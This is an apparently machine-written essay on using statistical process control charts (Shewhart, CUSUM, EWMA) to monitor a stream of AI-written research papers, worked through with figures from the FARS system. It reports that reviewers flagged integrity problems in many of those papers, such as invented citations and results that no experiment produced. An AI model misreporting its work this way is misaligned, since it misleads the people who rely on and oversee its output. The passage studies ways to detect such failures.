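# Statistical process control charts applied to streams of research outputs

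## Control charts and the streams of research they would watch

Statistical process control is a family of methods for judging a production process from samples of its output taken as it runs. The methods were first developed in the American telephone industry in the 1920s. The best-known tool is the control chart, which plots a measured property of the output in order of production, with lines marking how far the values normally vary. Manufacturers use these charts to decide when a process needs attention without examining every item.

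AI systems can now run experiments and write complete research papers faster than people can check the results. Could people monitor the process that produces the papers instead of checking each one, as manufacturers do with their products?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 publications and institutional records and concluded that a lack of trustworthy evaluation is now what most limits AI-assisted research. Writing and revising papers scales quickly, but validating the evidence and judging its soundness and novelty still take a lot of work. They add that making papers easier to produce does not by itself prove that more get submitted, though several observational studies associate the use of language models with rising submissions and strained reviewers.

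### The problem at Bell Telephone Laboratories

Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, faced a similar shortage. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931), he counted 201 parts in a telephone and roughly 110,000 more in the lines and equipment that connected one telephone to another. Factories made most of these parts by the million every year.

Manufacturers usually maintained quality by setting an upper and a lower tolerance for each part, gauging the parts, and scrapping or reworking any that fell outside. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, recalled two difficulties that this left unsolved. First, defective parts cost money, but so did finding the causes of the defects, and nobody had a good way to tell when further searching would cost more than it saved. Second, some tests destroy the thing tested.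 Engineers have to blow a fuse to measure how long it takes to blow, so they can't run this test on any fuse that reaches a customer.

Shewhart first proposed the control chart in a short memorandum, which the American standards institute NIST dates to 16 May 1924. A colleague had asked for a form of inspection report that would convey accurate information at a glance. In the memorandum, which Hunter reprints in *The First Control Chart*, Shewhart offered a chart of the percentage of defective apparatus, designed to indicate whether variations in that percentage were significant.

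The control chart rests on a distinction between two sources of variation, which Shewhart introduced with a simple experiment. If you write the letter *a* several times and try to make every copy identical, you will fail, because the paper is uneven, the pencil lead varies, and many other small influences act on your hand. Yet your letters stay within a certain range and remain recognisably yours. Statisticians now attribute this variation, which belongs to the process as it normally runs, to common causes. A special cause, which Shewhart called an "assignable cause", is something new, such as a broken pencil or a jogged elbow. *Uses of Shewhart Charts*, part of the documentation for SAS's statistical software, gives the failure of a particular machine and a wrongly recorded measurement as examples.

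A process is stable, or in a state of statistical control, when only common causes act on it. Its output still varies, but past experience lets one predict, within limits, how it will vary.

It is hard to tell by eye from the figures which kind of cause is at work. Shewhart tabulated a year of monthly inspections for two types of telephone apparatus. In May inspectors found 15 defective items among 498 of Type A, or 3.01 per cent. In February they had found 3 among 99 of Type B, or 3.03 per cent. Although the rates were nearly identical, the Type A result fell above Shewhart's upper limit, a sign of trouble, while the Type B result fell within the limits and could be put down to chance. This was mostly because of the sample sizes. Inspectors checked only about 150 Type B items in a typical month, compared with an average of more than 480 for Type A, and chance moves the rate more in smaller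 samples. Setting the limits three standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from his yearly averages, as is now customary, puts the upper limit near 2.5 per cent for Type A and 3.3 per cent for Type B.

Shewhart thought that experience, rather than a theorem, had to show whether the limits picked out causes that engineers could find. He reported a trial on about thirty telephone items, made in lots running into the millions a year. As engineers traced and removed the causes behind points outside the limits, the average share of defectives fell from 1.4 per cent in 1923–24 to 0.8 per cent in 1926. The trial had no comparison group, so other improvements in the factories may explain part of the fall. Shewhart also acknowledged that the trial showed only that points outside the limits had discoverable causes, and left open whether points inside them did too.

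A study of a cheaper insulating material partly filled the gap. Engineers took 204 measurements of electrical resistance and averaged them in groups of four. Several averages fell outside the control limits, and further research found several causes. After the engineers removed these causes, a new series of measurements stayed within the limits. Because the material was important, they still put considerable effort into looking for other causes, but found none.

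### Two kinds of limits

A control chart can only plot numbers. Shewhart found the everyday sense of quality as "goodness" too indefinite for practical use, so he worked with measurable properties instead. For a relay, an electrically operated switch, these might be capacity, inductance and resistance. A property that is measured on each output and plotted is called a quality characteristic. Shewhart conceded that any real object has many more characteristics than anyone measures, so the chart covers only some of them.

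Control limits and specification limits are two pairs of lines that can apply to the same characteristic, and they are easy to confuse. Control limits come from the past variation of the process, while specification limits come from the user, who decides what is acceptable regardless of how the process behaves.

Suppose a customer accepts shafts between 9.90 and 10.10 millimetres in diameter, and the lathe that makes them normally produces shafts between 9.97 and 10.03. The first two numbers are the specification limits, and the second two are the control limits. A shaft of 10.06 millimetres is good enough to ship, but it is also a signal that something has happened to the lathe. An older lathe with a normal range of 9.85 to 10.15 may be stable, with no special cause to find, and still make some shafts that the customer sends back. Improving it means changing the lathe or the way the factory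 uses it, since no single incident is to blame.

In product inspection, an inspector compares an item with specification limits and passes or rejects only that item. Process control is used to judge the process itself, so its conclusions extend to items nobody has examined. Shewhart stated explicitly in 1939 that calling a product statistically controlled is an inference from the pieces already made to those still to come. All the savings from process control depend on that inference. As a process becomes more stable, it needs less inspection, and where testing destroys the item, a record of stability is the main assurance a buyer can have.

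Inspection is still necessary when a process is stable. The production scheme that Shewhart sketched in 1931 ended with a screen, where inspectors checked every finished unit to protect the consumer. Even when the rate of defects is known, someone has to inspect the items to find out which ones are defective. This matters more to someone who plans to build on a particular paper than to someone buying fuses by the crate.

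### A stream of 166 papers

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a real stream of research that a control chart could watch. The stream comes from a Fully Automated Research System, built at Analemma, that does research on AI. The system's agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out their own steps, work in four stages. The first stage searches the literature and drafts a proposal around a single hypothesis, the second turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, the third runs them, and the last writes the paper. Nobody intervenes while a project is under way. In process control terms, the process consists of the model, the prompts and tools, the topics, the computing power and the system's own automatic checks.

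In its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, or just over 17 days, at a cost of about $186,000. That is an average of one paper every 2.51 hours, at about $1,120 each. A single study could take much longer than 2.51 hours, since many projects could run at the same time on a cluster of 160 graphics processors. The developers supplied nine starting topics and let the system move beyond them. The papers covered 67 topics, and 94 of the 166 papers fell outside the original nine.

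Two decisions by the developers make this stream unusually suitable for control charts. They published every completed paper from the run, including weak papers and negative results. A chart of hand-picked papers would reflect the selector's taste as much as the process. They also kept the hypotheses, plans, code, logs and results behind each paper, so readers can compare each manuscript with what the system ran.

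Checking the papers took more people and more time than producing them. One system wrote all 166 in two and a half weeks. An open call for volunteer reviewers drew 583 applications, from which Tang and colleagues selected 88 people, all with reviewing experience. Of these, 55 submitted at least one review. Between 21 March and 12 April 2026, they supplied 282 valid reviews of 140 papers. The other 26 papers, almost a sixth of the output, received none.

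The review form followed that of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave each paper an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, with 6 as the mark for acceptance. The instructions allowed for the kind of paper FARS writes. Shortness carried no penalty, and a well-motivated hypothesis that the experiments clearly refuted counted as a proper contribution. Reviewers also had to audit each paper's integrity, using the code, logs and raw output to look for eight kinds of failure, including invented citations, results that nobody could trace to an experiment, and methods that differed from those in the code.

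The 140 papers scored 3.23 on average. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10, and only 16 papers reached an average of 6. Fourteen of those 16 had a single reviewer, so the number would probably be lower with more reviews. The score of 6 is a specification limit because it comes from a conference's standard rather than from how FARS behaves. Control limits would have to be calculated from the scores in the stream, so a process could stay within them while producing papers that average 3.23.

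The other headline figure comes from the audit, in which reviewers flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, or 27.9 per cent. This resembles the fraction defective on Shewhart's first chart, except that it also depends on how many reviewers each paper had. Papers had between one and three reviewers, and a paper is counted if any one of them raised a flag. More reviewers mean more chances of a flag, so part of any rise or fall in the figure along the stream could come from the number of reviewers rather than from the papers.

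There are other reasons to be cautious about these numbers. They describe one system as it stood in early 2026. Its makers recruited the reviewers, and two of the reviewers named on the paper are also among its authors. Tang and colleagues ask readers to treat the exercise as structured expert analysis, not independent peer review. For process control, how reviewers got their papers matters at least as much. A factory would sample by a fixed rule, but these reviewers chose papers that interested them, with at most three reviewers to a paper. The 140 papers reviewed are therefore not a random sample of the 166, and the unread ones may well differ from the rest.

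### Stability and measurability

Two assumptions need testing before anyone charts a stream of research outputs. The first is that the process is stable, or that its operators can make it stable by removing special causes. Shewhart began his theory by warning that unknown causes do not always allow prediction. His example was that most people would bet on the proportion of heads in a hundred tosses of a coin thirty years from now, but few would bet on the price of a share. By 1939 he was reporting that, in his experience, almost all sets of data taken under presumably the same conditions failed to behave like random draws from a bowl. Conditions cannot obviously even be presumed the same for a research system that picks its own topics as it goes and depends on a language model its developers may replace.

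The other assumption is that the quality characteristic measures what the user cares about. Resistance in megohms was close to what the buyer of insulation wanted to know. The user of a research result wants it to be true, sound and useful. A volunteer's rating is at best a proxy for those qualities, and the next volunteer may disagree with it. A published finding can also take years to prove right or wrong. W. Edwards Deming, who edited Shewhart's 1939 book, described a similar delay in his foreword. He observed that a statistician in industry soon sees his predictions tested, while one in agriculture may wait years, by which time people may have forgotten the prediction.

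## How Shewhart and CUSUM charts separate a change from noise

Even if the process has been stable and the reviewers' flags measure something worth watching, users still have to distinguish a change in the system from chance variation. Reviewers flagged 27.9 per cent of the FARS papers they read. If they flagged nine of the next twenty, either could explain the increase. Users of a control chart decide between the two with a rule they fix before the data arrive.

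### Building a Shewhart chart

Before plotting any points, someone has to choose the quality characteristic, check that the measurements are sound, and put the outputs in order of production. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, treat this work as a separate phase before the baseline period.

The order of items is obvious on an assembly line, but FARS ran many projects at once, so a paper that it started early could finish late. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a paper on visual tools for supervising automated research, used the identification numbers of the first 103 FARS papers as their chronological order. That is reasonable, but the numbers have gaps (Tang and colleagues mention a paper numbered FA0297, although there are only 166 papers) and may not match the order in which FARS finished them.

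The analyst next uses a baseline period to measure how much the process varies when nothing unusual is happening. The analyst plots the baseline outputs in order and draws a centre line at their average, with control limits three standard deviations above and below it. If a baseline point falls outside the limits, someone looks for a special cause. If they find one and can remove it, they drop that point and recalculate. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn against dropping points merely because they look odd, since this biases the estimates. Once the baseline is clean, the limits stay fixed and the analyst plots each new output against them.

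A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, illustrates this with simulated measurements from a process with mean 50 and standard deviation 5. The centre line is 50, and the control limits are 35 and 65.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate the mean and standard deviation. On a chart of single values, the usual estimate of spread comes from the moving range, which is the absolute difference between consecutive values. For normally distributed data, dividing the average moving range by 1.128 estimates the standard deviation, so limits set at three standard deviations lie 2.66 average moving ranges from the centre line. If the process shifted halfway through the baseline, the shift would inflate the ordinary standard deviation and might make the limits too wide to reveal it, but it would enter only one of the moving ranges.

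The first seven simulated values in the textbook are 40.2, 56.2, 51.2, 60.7, 45.2, 49.8 and 52.5. Their average is 50.8 and their average moving range is about 8.9, which puts the estimated limits near 27 and 74. These limits are more than 50% wider than the true ones because seven points are far too few. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that a chart with estimated limits generally needs an impractically large baseline to perform like one with exact limits.

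When outputs come in groups, the chart can plot each group's average instead. Averaging *n* independent values divides the standard deviation by the square root of *n*, so averages of four vary half as much as single values. Analysts try to form groups so that a special cause will affect every member of a group, not just some. In a research stream, that would favour grouping papers that the system produced one after another. A companion chart usually tracks the spread within the groups, since a process can become more erratic while its average stays the same.

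For yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a paper has an integrity flag, the plotted value is the proportion of flagged items in a group. If the long-run proportion is *p* and each group has *n* items, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This formula comes from the binomial distribution, which assumes that every item has the same chance of being flagged and that items are flagged independently of one another. Papers from a single research pipeline may well break that assumption.

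Shewhart set control limits three standard deviations from the mean. He used Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most a ninth of a stable process's output can lie that far out, whatever the shape of its distribution. For a normal distribution, the share is 0.27 per cent. Narrower limits would lead people to search for special causes that do not exist, and wider ones would miss more real causes. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains that Shewhart chose three as a workable balance, mostly by weighing the cost of unnecessary searches.

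### How long a signal takes

Statisticians compare charts by their average run length (ARL), the average number of plotted points until a signal. A good chart has a long ARL while the process is stable and a short one after it changes. The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page, who defined ARL in 1954, used the ARL of a stable process as a measure of the expense of false alarms, and the ARL after a change as a measure of how much scrap a factory makes before anyone acts.

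Let *A* be the ARL of a Shewhart chart, the average number of points plotted up to and including the first one outside the limits. Assume the points are independent and each has probability *q* of falling outside. At least one point must be plotted. With probability 1 − *q* it falls inside the limits, and an average of *A* more points are needed. So A = 1 + (1 − q)A, which gives A = 1/q.

For single values from a stable normal process, *q* is 0.0027, and the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 points. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new mean and the lower limit is four below it. The probability of a signal becomes 0.02275 + 0.00003, or about 0.0228, and the ARL falls to about 44 points. The chart takes 6.3 points on average to detect a shift of two standard deviations, and two points to detect a shift of three.

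Individual waits vary widely around these averages. A chart of a stable process has a 24 per cent chance of giving a false alarm within its first 100 points. After a shift of one standard deviation, the chart signals within 31 points about half the time, but one time in ten it runs for more than 100 points without a signal.

Averaging measurements in groups detects small shifts with fewer measurements. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an ARL of about 4.5 groups of five, or 22 measurements, after a shift of one standard deviation, which is half the number needed when values are charted singly. Single values detect a shift of three standard deviations sooner, after two measurements on average, because the analyst doesn't have to wait for a group of five to fill.

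### Extra rules and their price

The three-sigma rule tests only the latest point and ignores the information in earlier ones. In the textbook's simulation, the mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 after the seventh value. All eight later values lie above the centre line, but the highest is 60.2, well below the limit of 65, so the chart gives no signal.

Practitioners have long added rules to catch such patterns. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, published the best-known set in 1956. Its rules treat each of these as a signal, in addition to a point beyond three standard deviations:

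- two out of three successive points more than two standard deviations from the centre line, on the same side
- four out of five successive points more than one standard deviation from it, on the same side
- eight points in a row on one side of it (other rulebooks use seven or nine)

The rule of eight detects a shift of one standard deviation sooner than the three-sigma rule. After the mean rises by that amount, each point has an 84 per cent chance of landing above the old centre line, so a run of eight arrives after about 19 points on average, compared with 44 points for a signal from the three-sigma rule. But the rule of eight, used alone, also gives more false alarms. In a stable process, each point is equally likely to fall on either side of the centre line, and a run of eight on one side occurs by chance once every 255 points on average.

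Combining rules raises the false alarm rate further. *Shewhart control chart rules*, a guide from the software company Analyse-it, puts the rate at one in 92 points for the three-sigma rule plus three such additions, four times the rate of the three-sigma rule alone. Such calculations became routine after *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) gave a simple method for finding the exact run lengths of a chart with extra rules.

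Well-chosen rules can still be useful on short charts. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* describes a simulation in which Jacob Anhøj generated 2,000 charts of 24 points each and shifted the mean by two standard deviations midway through 1,000 of them. Two rules based on runs gave a signal on 885 of the charts with a shift and 73 of those without one. However, a shift of that size is fairly large, and a stream of research may run for hundreds of papers. For long-term monitoring of small shifts, Analyse-it generally prefers to keep the three-sigma rule and add a second chart designed to detect them.

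### A proportion chart for the FARS flags

We can use the FARS figures to show how such a chart would perform. We treat 27.9 per cent as the known flag rate of a stable process and assume that the same number of reviewers check every paper with equal care. We group the papers in twenties, in order of production.

The standard deviation of a group's proportion is √(0.279 × 0.721/20), or 0.100, so the upper control limit is 0.279 + 0.301, or 0.580. A group gives a signal only if it contains at least twelve flagged papers (0.60), because eleven (0.55) is still inside the limit. The nine out of twenty in the opening question would not give a signal. Chance alone produces nine or more in about one group in thirteen.

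The lower limit is −0.022. Since a proportion cannot be negative, the chart has no usable lower limit, and even a group with no flags would give no signal. An improvement in the papers or a group of reviewers who had stopped looking for problems could therefore go unnoticed. Each group would need at least 24 papers for the lower limit to be above zero.

If the rate stays at 0.279, the probability of twelve or more flags in a group is 0.0026, or one false alarm in about 378 groups (7,600 papers). At the pace of the first run, FARS would take more than two years to write that many papers.

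Suppose the flag rate rises to 0.40, perhaps because of a faulty update to the model. This is a serious deterioration, with twelve more flawed papers in every hundred. But a typical group would have eight flagged papers, well short of the twelve needed for a signal, and the probability of a signal is only 0.057 per group. On average the chart would need almost 18 groups, or about 350 papers, to detect the change, which is more than twice as many papers as FARS wrote in its whole run. By then the system would on average have produced about 43 more flagged papers than at the old rate, even if reviewers checked each paper as soon as it appeared.

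### Adding up small deviations

In 1954 Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which accumulates evidence from one point to the next. The simplest version keeps a running total of each value's deviation from the baseline mean. In the textbook's simulation, this total stays within ten of zero for the first seven values. After the shift it climbs steadily, reaching 70 by the fifteenth value.

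A plain total is hard to judge, because it also wanders when the process is stable. The CUSUM chart corrects this by making a small deduction at every step and never letting the total fall below zero. Write *y* for the latest value's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations. The chart keeps one sum for increases and another for decreases:

Uₙ = max(0, Uₙ₋₁ + yₙ − k)

Lₙ = max(0, Lₙ₋₁ − yₙ − k)

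Both sums start at zero, and the chart signals when either exceeds a threshold, *h*. The deduction, *k*, is called the reference value, and analysts usually set it to half the shift they want to catch quickly, so *k* = ½ for a shift of one standard deviation. With that setting, each sum in a stable process moves down by half a standard deviation per step on average and keeps returning to zero. After an upward shift of one standard deviation, the upper sum rises by an average of half a standard deviation per step.

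Without the reset at zero, a long run of good output would move the cumulative sum past zero, away from the signal limit, and the chart would take longer to signal a later run of bad output.

With k = ½ and h = 5, the upper sum in the simulation is 0.14 just before the shift. The next five values take it to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so the CUSUM chart signals at the twelfth value, the fifth after the change. The three-sigma rule never signals in this series, and a rule of seven in a row signals at the thirteenth value. This single simulated series illustrates the CUSUM method but does not prove that it is better.

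A CUSUM chart also gives a rough estimate of when the change began, which is just after the sum was last at zero. This could help an operator connect a signal with an event such as a new version of a prompt, but the estimate can be well off. In the simulation, the sum was last at zero after the first value, which would date the change to the second value, six values too early. The average from the second value to the signal is 55.2, below the true new mean of about 56.5, because it includes values from before the shift.

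Average run lengths give a fairer comparison. With the same settings, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm once every 465 points on average and detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 10.4 points. The Shewhart chart takes an average of 44 points to detect that shift and gives false alarms more often.

The threshold h controls the balance between the two kinds of error. In SAS's table of run lengths, with k held at ½, raising h from 4 to 5 lengthens the average time between false alarms from 168 points to 465, but adds only two points to the delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation. Raising h from 5 to 6 lengthens the time between false alarms to 1,277 points and again adds two points to the delay. Each step multiplies the time between false alarms by about the same factor, while the delay grows by a constant amount.

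In 1982, James Lucas and Ronald Crosier suggested starting the sums at half the threshold instead of zero when a process restarts after a repair that may not have worked. If the fault remains, the chart then takes 6.4 points on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, at one in 430 points.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, is another way of using past values. It plots a running average in which the weight of each value shrinks with age. With a weight of 0.2, the latest value counts for 20 per cent of the average, the one before for 16 per cent, and the one before that for 12.8 per cent. Zwetsloot and colleagues find the EWMA simpler to understand than the CUSUM but call it an ad hoc method, without the CUSUM's theoretical guarantees. In practice they perform much alike,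 as the run lengths in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* show:

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart, single values | CUSUM (k = ½, h = 5) | EWMA (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370.4 | 465.4 | 465.5 |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The Shewhart chart outperforms the other two only for the largest shift. It is also better at catching a single abnormal output, which a running total or average dilutes. Zwetsloot and colleagues therefore support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart alongside one of the other two.

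### A CUSUM for flagged papers

An integrity flag is either present or absent, so measuring its distance from the mean in standard deviations is awkward. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, present a more general form of the CUSUM that works for any kind of data. It scores each observation by its log-likelihood ratio. This is the natural logarithm of the observation's probability after the change divided by its probability before the change. The score is positive when the observation fits the changed process better and negative when it fits the old one better. The chart adds up the scores and resets at zero as before:

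Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + score of observation n)

Page's version is a special case. For normal data and an upward shift of one standard deviation, the score is y − ½, which is why the reference value is half the shift.

The calculation needs only two scores to watch for a rise in the flag rate from 0.279 to 0.40. The probability that a paper is flagged is 0.40 after the change and 0.279 before it, a ratio of 1.434, whose logarithm is 0.360. The probabilities that a paper is clean are 0.60 and 0.721, and the logarithm of their ratio is −0.184. The operator adds 0.360 for every flagged paper, subtracts 0.184 for every clean one, and resets the total to zero whenever it would be negative.

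Tang and colleagues report the flags as totals and not in order, so the ten papers below are invented.

| Paper | Result | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0 − 0.184, reset | 0 |
| 2 | flagged | 0 + 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 3 | clean | 0.360 − 0.184 | 0.176 |
| 4 | clean | 0.176 − 0.184, reset | 0 |
| 5 | clean | 0 − 0.184, reset | 0 |
| 6 | flagged | 0 + 0.360 | 0.360 |
| 7 | flagged | 0.360 + 0.360 | 0.720 |
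| 8 | clean | 0.720 − 0.184 | 0.536 |
| 9 | flagged | 0.536 + 0.360 | 0.896 |
| 10 | flagged | 0.896 + 0.360 | 1.256 |

Half of these papers have flags, including four of the last five, but the sum is still far from a signal. The threshold has to be a little above 5 to give one false alarm in 7,600 papers, the same rate as the proportion chart. A sum starting at zero would need fifteen flagged papers in a row to reach that threshold.

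The threshold is so high because each paper carries little information. Before any resets, the sum falls by an average of 0.032 per paper at the old rate and rises by an average of 0.034 at the new rate. These averages are small compared with the effect of a single paper, which adds 0.360 if it has a flag and subtracts 0.184 if it doesn't. The sum tends to rise only if the true rate of flagged papers is above about 34 per cent, where the increases and decreases balance.

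### The fastest possible detection

Two mathematical results limit how well any chart can do with the same data. Both use a measure of delay that Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. It is the average delay in the worst case, considering every moment at which the change might come and every sequence of outputs that might precede it. The best chart has the shortest worst-case delay among those that keep the average time to a false alarm above a chosen minimum.

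Lorden proved that the CUSUM is optimal in the limit, meaning that the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest achievable one approaches 1 as false alarms become rarer. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, describes this as the first optimality result for the problem. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal on Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are not very rare. Xie and colleagues point out that his proof covers a slightly modified chart, which applies the reset one step later. Both versions signal at the same moment if the threshold is above zero.

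These theorems assume independent observations and exact knowledge of how the data behave before and after the change. They also depend on the choice of measure. According to work that Xie and colleagues cite, the Shewhart chart is optimal if the goal is to maximise the chance of a signal on the first observation after the change.

The theory also supplies a quick estimate of the delay. Let α be the false alarm rate per observation, and *D* the average score of an observation after the change. When false alarms are rare, the CUSUM's delay is approximately

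|ln α| / D

The logarithm explains why, in the SAS tables, making false alarms much rarer adds only a little delay. *D* measures how different the new process looks from the old one. For the FARS flags it is 0.0339, and with one false alarm in 7,600 papers the formula gives a delay of 8.94/0.0339, or about 260 papers, compared with 350 for the proportion chart.

This estimate is too pessimistic. The formula keeps only the term that dominates when false alarms are extremely rare. It corresponds to a threshold of 8.94, which guarantees a false alarm rate no higher than one in 7,600 papers, but the actual rate at that threshold would be closer to one in 300,000. Lowering the threshold until the actual rate is one in 7,600, and modelling the sum as a Markov chain, gives an average delay of about 134 papers. The formula also overestimates the delay in the textbook case of normal data. For a one-sided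 chart with k = ½ and h = 5, it predicts a delay of 13.7 points, while SAS's tables give 10.4.

So the CUSUM would detect the rise to 0.40 in well under half the time the proportion chart takes. At the pace of FARS's first run, the CUSUM would need two weeks of output (134 papers) instead of five, with about 16 extra flagged papers instead of 43. The 134-paper figure assumes the sum is at zero when the change comes, which is the worst case because a sum already above zero would reach the threshold sooner.

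The CUSUM's advantage depends on the size of the change. If the flag rate rose only to 0.35, the same CUSUM would need roughly 320 papers to detect the change, and the proportion chart about 1,000. If it jumped to 0.60, both would need about 35. Zwetsloot and colleagues stress that users should design a CUSUM around the smallest shift that matters to them, and that it is not meant to catch shifts of every size efficiently. Someone who cared about a rise to 0.35 would choose different scores and have to accept a longer wait.

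All these run lengths treat 0.279 as the exact baseline rate, but it is an estimate from 140 papers with a standard error of 0.038. The true rate could easily be 0.317. In that case the proportion chart would give a false alarm about once in 2,400 papers instead of once in 7,600. The CUSUM would be affected more, giving a false alarm about once in 1,000 papers, because 0.317 is close to 0.34, the rate at which its sum stops drifting back to zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 2,000 reviewed papers, twelve times as many as FARS wrote.

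## Whether an AI research pipeline is a stable process

Reading 2,000 papers would give a precise estimate of the baseline flag rate only if there were a single rate. If FARS is stable, every paper it writes, past or future, has the same probability of being flagged as long as the same common causes act on the process. The binomial control limits also assume that the flags are independent.

### A prediction about unwritten papers

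*On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) distinguishes enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study informs action on the items being studied, as when a buyer tests samples of ore to decide what to pay for the shipload. An analytic study informs action on the process that produced the items, as when a farmer compares varieties of wheat before choosing what to sow. Deming's test for telling them apart was to imagine examining every item. This would answer an enumerative question, apart from errors of measurement, but inspecting all of last week's output would still leave an analytic question open.

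How many of the 166 FARS papers reviewers would flag is an enumerative question. Reviewers flagged 39 of the 140 they read, so the total is between 39 and 65, and reading the other 26 would give the exact number. Whether to let FARS write another 166 papers with lighter checking is an analytic question, and reading more of the first batch cannot settle it.

The standard error of 0.038 on the flag rate accounts for chance variation in which papers were flawed, but not for a change in conditions. Deming insisted that no statistical method can extrapolate beyond the conditions studied, and that only knowledge of the subject can fill the gap. He quoted a letter from a large airline promising that nine of its new aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before they entered service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition. In another case,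 two years of tests on a railway showed that the number of loaded cars in a train had little to do with the weight of iron ore in each car. The result was useful because the engineers were confident that it would hold the following year, which statistical theory could not have shown.

Provost's *Analytical studies* compares an enumerative study to sampling a pond and an analytic study to sampling a river, which rain and snowmelt may change by tomorrow. Provost thinks a record of stability should strengthen belief in a prediction but not guarantee it. How far to trust a stable-looking chart of AI research therefore depends on what is likely to change in the pipeline.

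### New models

The language model is the most obvious possible source of instability. In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) ran their own system, the AI Scientist, with older and newer models. Papers scored higher when the model was newer and when the system used more computing power on each paper.

The scores came from an Automated Reviewer, a program that uses a language model to write five reviews and combine them into a verdict. On conference papers from 2025, it matched the real decisions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) of 66 per cent, where guessing would give about 50. Human reviewers achieved the same figure in an earlier experiment. The program may also be biased towards the prose of newer models, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But changing the model clearly changes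 the process, even when the results improve.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks. FARS would write about 470 papers in that time. The proportion chart needs about 350 papers to detect a rise in the flag rate from 0.279 to 0.40, so three-quarters of the model's time in the lead would pass before a signal, leaving only about 120 papers for a baseline. The CUSUM needs 134 papers and would leave about 335 for the baseline, a sixth of the 2,000 that a precise estimate requires. Reviewers would also have to keep up, and at the FARS volunteers' rate of 140 papers in 23 days, they would cover only about 300 of the 470.

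The problem is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest. An operator who wants a stable process can keep one model version for as long as its provider offers it, even if a rival has overtaken it. Operators who do replace a model don't need a chart to detect the change. The standard remedy is to treat each configuration of model, prompts and tools as a new process with its own baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend a separate maintenance phase, in which users regularly check whether the old baseline still fits and go back to an earlier phase if it doesn't.

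Collecting a new baseline takes time, though, and the operator has little protection against undetected changes in the meantime. Self-starting charts, which Douglas Hawkins proposed in 1987, let monitoring begin after a handful of papers. They compare each new value with the average and spread of the earlier values, then add it to that record unless it triggers a signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues caution that these methods rest on strict assumptions that may be impossible to verify, and that their performance depends on the earliest estimates.

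Another risk is that an undetected fault can shift the baseline. In the simulated series from the previous section, the first seven values average 50.8, and then the true mean rises to about 56.5. If five values typical of the new mean enter the record without a signal, the running average reaches 53.2, about two-fifths of the way to the new mean. Later values would look normal because the chart would compare them with this raised baseline. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite advice to go back and analyse the whole series once enough data have accumulated.

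### New topics

Even with a fixed model, FARS's task would vary because the system chose its own subjects. More than half of its papers fell outside the starting topics, and the largest group of these, 13 papers, was on AI safety and alignment.

*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* gives some evidence that the output changed during the run. Among the first 103 papers, later ones generally scored higher. Complaints about weak comparisons and missing detail about methods became less common, while complaints about testing on only one task or dataset became more common. Many topics appeared in short bursts, and some fields consistently scored better than others.

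This evidence is suggestive at best. The scores came from an automated reviewing service, and a language model extracted the complaints from the service's reviews before people checked and grouped them. The topic frequencies are moving averages over ten papers, and a moving average of random data also rises and falls in waves. A control chart of the same scores would help show whether the upward trend was more than chance.

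The effect of varied topics on the chart depends on their order. If hard and easy topics arrive in random order and in constant proportions, every paper has the same overall chance of a flag, and the proportion chart works as designed. If the topics come in bursts, one group of twenty may be mostly hard ones, and the chart may signal even though FARS is handling each kind as well as before.

Grouping papers by topic would separate the two explanations if each topic had enough papers. But the 166 papers cover 67 topics, an average of about 2.5 papers per topic, and no topic has more than 13. Quality engineers call the deliberate choice of groups rational subgrouping. Zwetsloot and colleagues stress that it takes knowledge of the process and that simply putting several items together is not enough.

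Factories that make many products in small batches have a similar problem. They use short-run charts, which plot how far each item is from its product's usual value, in that product's standard deviations, so that many products can share one chart. Hospitals also adjust for risk, by estimating each patient's chance of a bad outcome and then monitoring whether outcomes are worse than estimated.

A CUSUM can adjust for difficulty in the same way. The rise in the flag rate from 0.279 to 0.40 multiplies the odds of a flag by 1.72. Suppose, purely for illustration, that papers on an easy topic normally have a 15 per cent chance of a flag and papers on a hard topic 45 per cent, and that the chart watches for the same increase in the odds on both. The scores for each paper would then be:

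| Topic | Normal flag rate | Score if flagged | Score if clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.15 | +0.441 | −0.103 |
| All papers, unadjusted | 0.279 | +0.360 | −0.184 |
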